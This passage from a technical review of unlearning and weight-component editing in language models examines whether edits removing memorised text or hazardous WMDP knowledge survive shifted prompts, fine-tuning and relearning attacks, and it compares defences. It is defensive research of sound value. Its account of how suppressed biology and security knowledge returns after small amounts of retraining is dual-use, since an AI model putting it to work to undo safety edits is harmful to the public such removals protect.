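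Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component, so an editor can't remove it by deleting another component. Before producing logits, a transformer divides its final activation vector by roughly the vector's length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector shortens the vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Suppose the vector has length 10 and the correct logit is 5, of which one head supplies 0.5. If removing the head shortens the vector to 9.8, the new logit is 4.5 × 10/9.8, or about 4.59, so it falls by 0.41 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

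*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of inactive backups in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for supplying the name. Before any deletion, the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 2.57. Deleting all three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Deleting the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of deleting each head individually.

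Backups like these are hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component under any measurement made on one component at a time in the intact model. Causal importance scores probably have the same weakness, because training never switches off a component with a score of 1.

Their solution is to delete the known components first and then look for others that have become more important. The score for a candidate is

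(effect of deleting it after the known components are gone) − (effect of deleting it in the intact model)

A component whose importance hasn't changed scores near zero, even if it was important all along. Among the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small, this score ranked a true backup above a non-backup 94% of the time. The best score based only on the intact model did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Deleting other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the 94% to about 40%, so the result depended on deleting the right heads.

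After deleting a rank-one component, an editor could repeat the same procedure until no new backups appear. However, Gong and colleagues tested it only on attention heads, and each further deletion increases the risk of side effects.

Some behaviours seem to lack a strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that several models use to process animacy, removed them, and repeated the same search, but found no strong, compact replacement. The paper cautions that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many connections, or if finding it required different data or a different objective.

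### When one component serves several behaviours

A component can also do more than the editor wants to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their four-block model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it predicts with a probability of 0.586. Deleting one attention subcomponent in the last block makes "his" the most likely next word, so the model still predicts a possessive but gets the gender wrong. Part of the information about gender comes from an MLP subcomponent in the first block that is active on women's names and text about women. This subcomponent is also active in several unrelated contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones, so deleting it to change the pronoun could also change the model's predictions on scientific text.

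The rank-one format allows this, because two rank-one components that share a read direction add up to another rank-one component:

u₁v^T + u₂v^T = (u₁ + u₂)v^T

The same is true if they share a write direction. Bushnaq and colleagues point to a theoretical network in which eight separate circuits can merge this way, although only one is in use at a time. VPD's penalty on frequently active components is meant to keep such circuits separate.

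With narrow target data, mechanisms can merge even if they share neither direction. Suppose a matrix copies two numbers through two independent mechanisms, one for each number, and that the numbers are always equal in the target data. A single component M can then do both jobs:

```
  W           M            W − M
[1 0]     [0.5 0.5]     [ 0.5 -0.5]
[0 1]     [0.5 0.5]     [-0.5  0.5]
```

Suppose a layer's weight matrix is the 2×2 identity, made up of two mechanisms that each copy one input coordinate to the output, and an editor has found only one component of it, a matrix M whose entries are all 0.5. On the input (1, 1), M alone gives the correct output, (1, 1), and subtracting M from the weights changes the layer's output to (0, 0). But on (1, 0), which uses only one of the mechanisms, subtracting M changes the output from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). An editor who has only M can't remove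 one mechanism and keep the other.

Training on non-target text discourages such a merger because M would disturb inputs like (1, 0), but it offers less protection if those inputs are rare in that text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey cite merging to explain why the two import prompts give only 77 subcomponents in the targeted decomposition but activate 1,708 in the full one. Merging may not explain the whole difference, because the training losses also differed. For example, the targeted runs had no penalty on frequently active components. That penalty would not separate two mechanisms that are always active together, since merging them also lowers the penalty.

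### Whether two decompositions find the same components

If components belong to the model and not to the method that found them, decompositions started from different random numbers (seeds) should find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD five times on the four-block model. They matched each vector from one run with the most similar vector from another and averaged the cosine similarities. This average is called the mean maximum cosine similarity. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

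| What they compared | Similarity between trained runs | Similarity before training |
|---|---|---|
| Write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 | not reported |

The runs agree much more than they would by chance, but a typical subcomponent from one run has no close copy in another. Whole subcomponents score lower than single vectors because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read vectors and their write vectors. If those similarities are both 0.53, the similarity of the matrices is only 0.28.

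Transcoders, which approximate each layer's computation with a large set of simple features, can be much more consistent between runs. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations had a similarity of 0.81 between runs, but those trained to reproduce the final output, as VPD is, had a similarity of only 0.44. Matching only the output seems to leave more ways to describe the layers in between.

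The targeted decompositions of the two import prompts agreed more closely than the full decompositions did, but the task was easier because there were far fewer components to find. Two runs can also agree because both merged the same mechanisms into one component, so close agreement doesn't prove that each component is a single mechanism.

Agreement was weakest for the write vectors of the query and key matrices. An attention layer decides how much one token should attend to another by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Rotating both vectors by the same angle leaves the dot product unchanged:

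```
query (1, 0), key (1, 0):   1
query (0, 1), key (0, 1):   1
query (1, 0), key (0, 1):   0
```

A decomposition can find a rotated query-key pair that works as well as the original one. Partial masks should prevent this drift, because they mix learned components with original weights, and a rotated key does not work with an unrotated query. But Vigouroux and Sharkey find that the query and key write vectors are consistently less stable than others, which suggests some drift remains. They think similar drift probably affects the directions that pass information between the two matrices of an MLP.

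Drift matters for deletion because subtracting u′v^T from a matrix that contains uv^T leaves (u − u′)v^T behind. If u and u′ have length 1 and differ by 30 degrees, the leftover vector u − u′ is about half as long as u. At 60 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.5, it is as long as u, so the edit has replaced the component with another of equal strength instead of deleting it.

Two runs can also return different pieces because a mechanism of rank two or more has no unique division into rank-one pieces. The two-by-two identity matrix, for instance, is the sum of one piece that copies the first number and one that copies the second, but it is also the sum of M and W − M in the example above. This disagreement is harmless if the editor deletes the whole mechanism, because the pieces from each run have the same sum. If the editor deletes only one piece, the result depends on the seed.

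This may not be the main reason for the low scores. Grouping related subcomponents should then have raised them considerably, but it raised them only from 0.28 to 0.32. The small gain may be partly due to the grouping method, which Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune carefully.

They also question whether a network has only one correct decomposition. Networks may be easy to train partly because many different settings of the weights work equally well, and there may similarly be many equally faithful ways to divide the weights. They think a decomposition's faithfulness to the network's computation probably matters more than its consistency between seeds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports part of this argument, reporting that a search for circuits, the sets of connections behind a behaviour, can return circuits with different structures that perform the same function.

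When two circuits can each produce the same behaviour, either may be enough to explain it, but deleting one may leave the other to do the same job. Making the same edit using decompositions from two random seeds and comparing the effects on the model would be informative, but neither Bushnaq and colleagues nor Vigouroux and Sharkey report doing this.

### How the choice of test text hides damage

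Even when an edit spills over, the usual tests may not show it. The invented edits below illustrate what two common statistics can miss.

| Effect of the edit | Average KL divergence | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 on every token | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5 on one token in 1,000, none elsewhere | 0.005 | 0 |
| 5 on one token in 50, none elsewhere | 0.1 | 5 |

The average change per token can be the same whether an edit changes every token slightly or severely damages one token in 1,000. The 99th percentile is the value that only 1% of tokens exceed, so it shows severe damage to one token in 50 but not to one in 1,000. Vigouroux and Sharkey call their 99th-percentile figure "worst-case", but in a sample of 100,000 tokens, nearly 1,000 could change drastically without affecting it. Also reporting the largest changes, with the surrounding text, would help to show whether they have something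 in common.

No statistic can reveal damage to the model's predictions on text that the test leaves out. Side effects are often most likely on text that resembles the target, and random text contains little of it. K-FADE, for example, came much closer to the retrained model on general facts than on the invented authors it was meant to keep. If deleting the numpy components also ruined the abbreviations of other Python libraries, and these made up one token in 10,000, a divergence of 5 on each would add only 0.0005 to the average divergence.

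Deleting a weight component u v^T has the greatest direct effect where v·x is furthest from zero, so an editor can search a large sample for such places and test the model there instead of guessing which text is related. Vigouroux and Sharkey did something similar for their CSS subcomponents. They ran the edited model on 100 random samples of code and text and examined the five sequences in each language where the subcomponent was active most often. There they noticed that the hyphen subcomponent responds to CSS snippets inside other files. One hundred samples are too few to find rare uses, but the same search over millions of tokens would need only the unedited model's activations and one dot product per token.

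## Whether the removed behaviour returns

A behaviour removed by an edit can reappear when someone changes the prompt or trains the model further. A new prompt does not change the weights, so any memorised text it recovers was still stored in the edited model, except for tokens the model could have predicted without memorising the text. A behaviour that returns after further training is harder to interpret, because the training could have taught it again from scratch.

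### Shifted prompts

Merullo and colleagues repeated a stress test from Huang, Yang and Potts's study of verbatim memorisation. The test shifts the position of the prompt. They measured how many tokens of the original continuation each edited model still reproduced. The last two rows give the earlier study's results for two older methods.

| Edit | Original prompt | Shifted prompt |
|---|---|---|
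| Curvature edit | 6.6 tokens | 13.3 tokens |
| Truncated SVD | 6.3 | 12.8 |
| BSN | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 |

Merullo and colleagues conclude that the three newer edits are more robust, because the recited length grew by 5 to 7 tokens after them and by 13 to 16 after the older ones. In proportion, however, it grew more after the newer edits, roughly doubling after each, compared with rises of 57% and 84% after the older ones. The figures come from separate studies, so neither comparison is exact. The length after the shift is more informative than the increase. If the suffixes had the usual 48 tokens, the curvature-edited model still reproduced just over a quarter of an average suffix.

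These lengths also vary widely between passages. For BSN, the shifted average is 9.8 tokens with a spread of 14.4, presumably a standard deviation. Lengths can't be negative, so a spread that wide means that many passages yielded almost nothing and some yielded long stretches. The curvature edit has a narrower spread of 9.3 tokens around an average of 13.3. Merullo and colleagues don't report how many passages the model reproduced in full.

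They also did not retrain the edited models. They expect that memorised text would resurface after further tuning, but the study they cite for this, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), examined other methods.

### Rebuilding one deleted component

A single linear layer shows why further training might restore a deleted component quickly. Suppose an editor deletes σ u v^T from the layer's weight matrix W, where u and v are unit vectors, leaving W′ = W − σ u v^T. Someone then trains the layer on the input v, with the original output Wv as the target and half the squared error as the loss. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights as follows.

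```
error        W′v − Wv = −σu
gradient     −σ u v^T
new matrix   W′ + ησ u v^T
```

The gradient has exactly the shape of the missing component, so each step restores a fraction η of whatever is still missing. After n steps the restored share is

1 − (1 − η)^n

With η = 0.1, this is 52% after 7 steps, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44. These percentages don't depend on the size of the component.

The speed of recovery depends on the input. On varied text, each step restores on average a fraction η × E[(v·x)²] of what is still missing, if the rest of each input is unrelated to v. When E[(v·x)²] is 0.01 instead of 1, restoring 90% takes about 2,300 steps instead of 22. By this calculation, ordinary training would be slow to restore a low-curvature component whose read direction ordinary text rarely uses, and training on a memorised passage that uses the direction would be much faster.

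Training on one input can also partly restore the response to another. Suppose an input x has length 1 and lies at 60 degrees to v, so v·x = 0.5. Training on x alone until its error is zero restores a quarter of the layer's response to v. Training on several related inputs can restore more, so retraining on some removed items may bring back others.

The calculation leaves out most of what happens in a real network. Training text provides next tokens as targets, not a layer's original outputs, and unrelated text contains no information about what the deleted component used to output. All the layers change at once, so the network may learn to produce the behaviour in a new way. Different examples also change the weights in different directions.

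A layer that had never contained the component would also learn 90% of σ u v^T in twenty-two steps on v, so a quick return doesn't prove that the edit left something behind. In a real network, though, an edited model probably has a head start over one that never learned the behaviour. Its earlier layers still produce v and its later layers still react to u, so training has to rebuild only the link between them.

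### Telling return from new learning

One way to separate the two is to retrain the model on some of the removed items and test it on the others. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this design, which comes from earlier work by Deeb and Roger, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They make a model forget a set of questions, retrain it on 80% of them and test it on the remaining 20%. The two parts must share as little information as possible, or the retraining will teach the model some of the test answers.

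Memorised passages suit this design well because the text of one web page seldom reveals the wording of another. Someone could retrain the curvature-edited model on 400 of its 500 test passages, then count how many of the other 100 it recites. Any passages it recited from those 100 must have remained in the weights, since the retraining could hardly have taught them.

If the removed behaviour is a general skill, the test needs a control as well as held-out items. Retraining a model on some Korean documents will make it better at reading others, whether or not it could read Korean before. The control is a model that was never trained on the forget data and goes through the same retraining. If the edited model learns faster than the control, some of the skill survived the edit.

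A control is also necessary because a model can do well on examples it never saw. *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) compares edited image classifiers with controls retrained from scratch without the deleted data, and also measures accuracy after relearning. In one test, the deleted data were individual photographs from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The retrained control still classified 69.5% of the deleted photographs correctly because it had learned from similar ones. An edited network with the same score may therefore retain nothing from the deleted photographs, and its score could rise quickly with more training for the same reason the control's would.

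A network can also score close to the control on accuracy and still be distinguishable from it. In the same test, a network produced by an unlearning method called SalUn scored 74.9%, about five points above the control, but an attack that examined each photograph separately could tell the two networks apart with an AUC of 0.89.

If training a control model would take too much compute, researchers could instead retrain the edited model on both the removed passages and comparable ones it had never seen, and compare how quickly it learns each set. If it learns the removed passages no faster than the new ones, the test gives no evidence that it retained them. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally predictable.

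The strength of the retraining also matters, because almost any edit can look permanent after one short run with a small step size. Lee and colleagues therefore retrain at several step sizes and report the run that recovers the most of the removed behaviour. Each of the three studies below covers a different part of a complete test.

| Study | Retrained on | Tested on | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
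| Lee and colleagues | Material to be forgotten | Other material of the same kind | A model that never saw such material |
| Xiao and colleagues | 80% of the forgotten questions | The other 20% | The original model's score |
| McKinney and colleagues | General text, related harmless papers or part of the forget set | Questions on the forgotten subject | The original model after the same training |

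### Return through ordinary fine-tuning

Removed behaviour can return even if nobody is trying to restore it. McKinney and colleagues took Zephyr-7B models that had been edited with K-FADE, RMU or ELM and scored about 30% on the biology questions in WMDP. They trained each model for 200 steps on Wikitext, a collection of general encyclopaedia articles. The RMU and ELM models returned to the original model's score of 64.3%.

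Two hundred steps on general Wikitext articles could not have taught a model that much specialised biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. The training only had to undo whatever was suppressing it. K-FADE held up best in this test, but McKinney and colleagues had also used Wikitext to estimate the curvature that K-FADE uses to limit side effects. Fine-tuning on other general text might disturb the edit more.

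K-FADE was less durable when the training text was closer to the forgotten subject. Training on harmless biology and virology papers brought the suppressed answers back. A developer who fine-tunes an edited model for legitimate biology work could therefore reverse the edit by accident.

One reason for such reversals may be the shape of the loss after narrow training. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* describes experiments on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on data with varying proportions of narrow material, then resumed training on its original kind of text and tracked the loss on the narrow material. A step δ changes that loss by approximately

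g·δ + ½ δ^T H δ

where g is the slope of the loss and H its Hessian. The first term raises the loss when the new training pushes against the fine-tuned behaviour. The second, which depends on curvature, can raise it even when the two kinds of training don't conflict at all.

In the experiments, the curvature term mattered more as the proportion of narrow data increased, and the loss became steadily sharper along the direction in which later training moved the weights. This would explain why the effects of fine-tuning last longer when general text is mixed in, which was already a known remedy.

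The account concerns behaviour that fine-tuning adds. It applies most naturally to methods that train a model to suppress something, because the suppression is itself a new behaviour learned from narrow data. Deleting a component is different because the editor calculates the change instead of training the model. Measurements would be needed to show whether the loss is similarly sharp around such an edit.

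Later training can also reinforce an edit. Vahedifar and colleagues look for weights that matter for the deleted data but not for the retained data. They reset these weights to random values and let the network use them for its next task, so that new material overwrites the old. They say this overwriting is not guaranteed. Only 0.06% of the weights belonged to this group, and most of the weights that mattered for the deleted data also mattered for the retained data.

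Goodfire suggests more training to restore the arithmetic that the curvature edit damages, but this fine-tuning might also restore recitation. Anyone who tries it should repeat the recitation test afterwards, including with shifted prompts.

### Identical outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues tested whether perfect behaviour after an edit would be enough to prevent relearning. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and chose Korean as the ability to remove. As a control, they trained a second model of the same design on only the English half. Its outputs represent what perfect unlearning should produce.

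They then trained two networks to imitate the control's next-token probabilities in both languages. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both produced outputs almost identical to the control's. Finally, the researchers trained all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps.

The network that started out bilingual relearned Korean much faster than the control, while the one that started from random weights learned it at about the control's pace. A second experiment, where the aim was to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division, gave the same pattern.

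So two models can give nearly the same outputs even when one has weights that give it a large head start in relearning the removed behaviour. Exact match, KL divergence and benchmark accuracy can't detect this head start because they only measure outputs. A component edit could score very well on all three and still be easy to reverse. However, the experiment doesn't show that deletion would behave the same way as imitation, since imitation doesn't require removing any particular part of the network's weights.

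Tests on larger models give similar results for methods that train a model to forget. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions, two from a version of WMDP without duplicates and one about the dates of twentieth-century events. Each cell below gives accuracy on the held-out 20% of the questions, first after unlearning and then after retraining on the other 80%.

| Method | Computer security | Biology | Dates |
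|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 33.0%, then 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 29.9%, then 58.8% | 27.0%, then 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 32.7%, then 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 22.8%, then 26.4% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

RMU pushes the model's activations on forget text towards a random direction, and MLP Breaking makes each MLP's output perpendicular to its original output. Both methods brought accuracy close to guessing, but retraining reversed most of that effect on questions it had left out. On the computer security set, RMU also lowered general-knowledge accuracy (MMLU) from 65.1% to 52.8%, yet the model still relearned almost everything.

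McKinney and colleagues got a similar result when they retrained on a small part of the WMDP biology forget set. Nearly all of the original accuracy returned within 200 steps, and none of the three methods they tested prevented this.

### Dominant and minor directions

The techniques in the last two rows of the table avoid certain directions in the activations. Xiao and colleagues first collected the MLP outputs on the forget set and found the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. These are directions in the activations, not components of a weight matrix. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest.

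For each direction, they measured how much of the change from unlearning the retraining reversed:

(after unlearning − after retraining) / (after unlearning − original)

Suppose an activation has the value 10 along some direction in the original model, 2 after unlearning and 9.5 after retraining. Retraining has then reversed 7.5/8, or about 94%, of the change. This ratio was often above 90% along dominant directions and much lower along minor ones. Unlearning had mostly changed activations along the dominant directions, where retraining could easily undo its effect.

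Xiao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the network responds linearly to small weight changes. The share of the change that T retraining steps reverse is then about

1 − exp(−c s² T)

where s² is the variance of the activations along the direction and c is a constant. This has nearly the same form as the calculation for one layer, because (1 − η)^n is close to exp(−ηn) when η is small. If c s² is 0.1, 22 steps reverse 89% of the change. If the variance is a hundred times smaller, they reverse about 2%.

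The researchers' own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the training signal acts mainly through the minor ones. An earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes dominant directions from the gradient instead. Most of the improvement in the table comes from CIR, which cut computer security accuracy after retraining from 55.8% to 37.2%. Adding MCU to CIR lowered it to 31.6%. MCU did much less without CIR, and when added to RMU it lowered accuracy only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

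To test whether the choice of directions mattered, the researchers kept CIR in place and removed 32 dominant directions, the 32 ranked just below them, or 32 random ones. After retraining, accuracy on computer security was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6% respectively. This supports the explanation, since removing the other sets of 32 directions didn't help.

The evidence from biology is weaker. The same comparison there, with eight directions, gave 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. Changing the number of dominant directions from two to four lowered the result from 36.7% to 24.3%, so a gap of three points could easily come from the settings.

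Deleting components in flat directions does not guarantee that the curvature edit is durable, because Xiao and colleagues measure variance on the forget set, while Merullo and colleagues measure curvature on general text. A direction that is barely active on general text can be among the most active on a memorised passage. Together, the two results suggest that the edit might hold up fairly well under training on unrelated text but badly under training on the memorised passages. Retraining on each kind of text would test this.

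### Copying the edited model into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues' imitation experiment also suggests a remedy, because a network that started from random weights copied the control's outputs without gaining a head start in learning Korean. Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues asked whether distillation would still avoid the head start if the teacher was an imperfectly edited model instead of an ideal control.

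"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" tests three methods of making models forget Korean, or multiplication and division. The first raises the loss on the forget data, the second trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on that data, and the third is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Each resulting model was then distilled into a new network of the same size with random starting weights. In every case the new network relearned the removed material more slowly than the model it was distilled from, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

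The teacher's performance limits the copy's. On arithmetic, the RMU model scored 62% on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, while the model trained towards even probabilities scored 80% and 1.3%. The copy of the RMU model resisted relearning less well. A copy of the curvature-edited model would presumably inherit that model's arithmetic errors unless the developer repaired them first.

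Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a partial version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the edited model's weights and then repairs them by distillation from the undamaged version. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × edited weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. More damage made the removal harder to reverse but took longer to repair. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, but for arithmetic α had to be about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than α.

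At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. Two earlier methods designed to resist relearning lost much of their effect over 500 steps of retraining.

UNDO's results were less impressive on a more realistic model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B. After Lee and colleagues made it forget the WMDP subjects and applied UNDO, the model relearned them more slowly under all the conditions they tried. However, its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved similar trade-offs between durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the cause was too little repair, because they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original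 training data.

A deleted component is easy to rebuild because deleting σ u v^T leaves the earlier layers that produce v and the later layers that respond to u. Distillation might therefore suit component edits, since a fresh network learns only from the edited model's outputs and should not develop either part unless something else requires it. This is still a prediction, because all the edits in the distillation experiments came from training a model to forget.

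### Applying the same edit again

A developer who keeps control of the weights has a cheaper option, which is to repeat the edit after each round of fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues store the change that K-FADE made to the original model and add it to the fine-tuned one:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (edited weights − original weights)

Reapplying K-FADE's weight changes takes one addition per weight and no new curvature estimate. It lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions again, even in models that had trained directly on part of the forget set. Reapplying the changes from RMU and ELM also worked, but much less well. Even with K-FADE, reapplication restored only part of the original suppression, so the claim that it maintains unlearning with little compute needs some qualification.

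The further fine-tuning moves the weights, the less well a stored change fits them. In the one-layer example, 22 steps of retraining bring the deleted component back to 90% of its original strength. Subtracting the full σ u v^T again overshoots and leaves the component at −10%. An editor could avoid this by measuring what the matrix currently transmits from v to u and removing exactly that amount, using the formula Christensen and Smith applied to athletes' names. This method would still miss any new route that fine-tuning had created.

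Reapplying the change after fine-tuning could work for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service, because the company can do this before putting the model back into use. It offers no protection once the weights are public, since anyone who fine-tunes their own copy can leave the change out.
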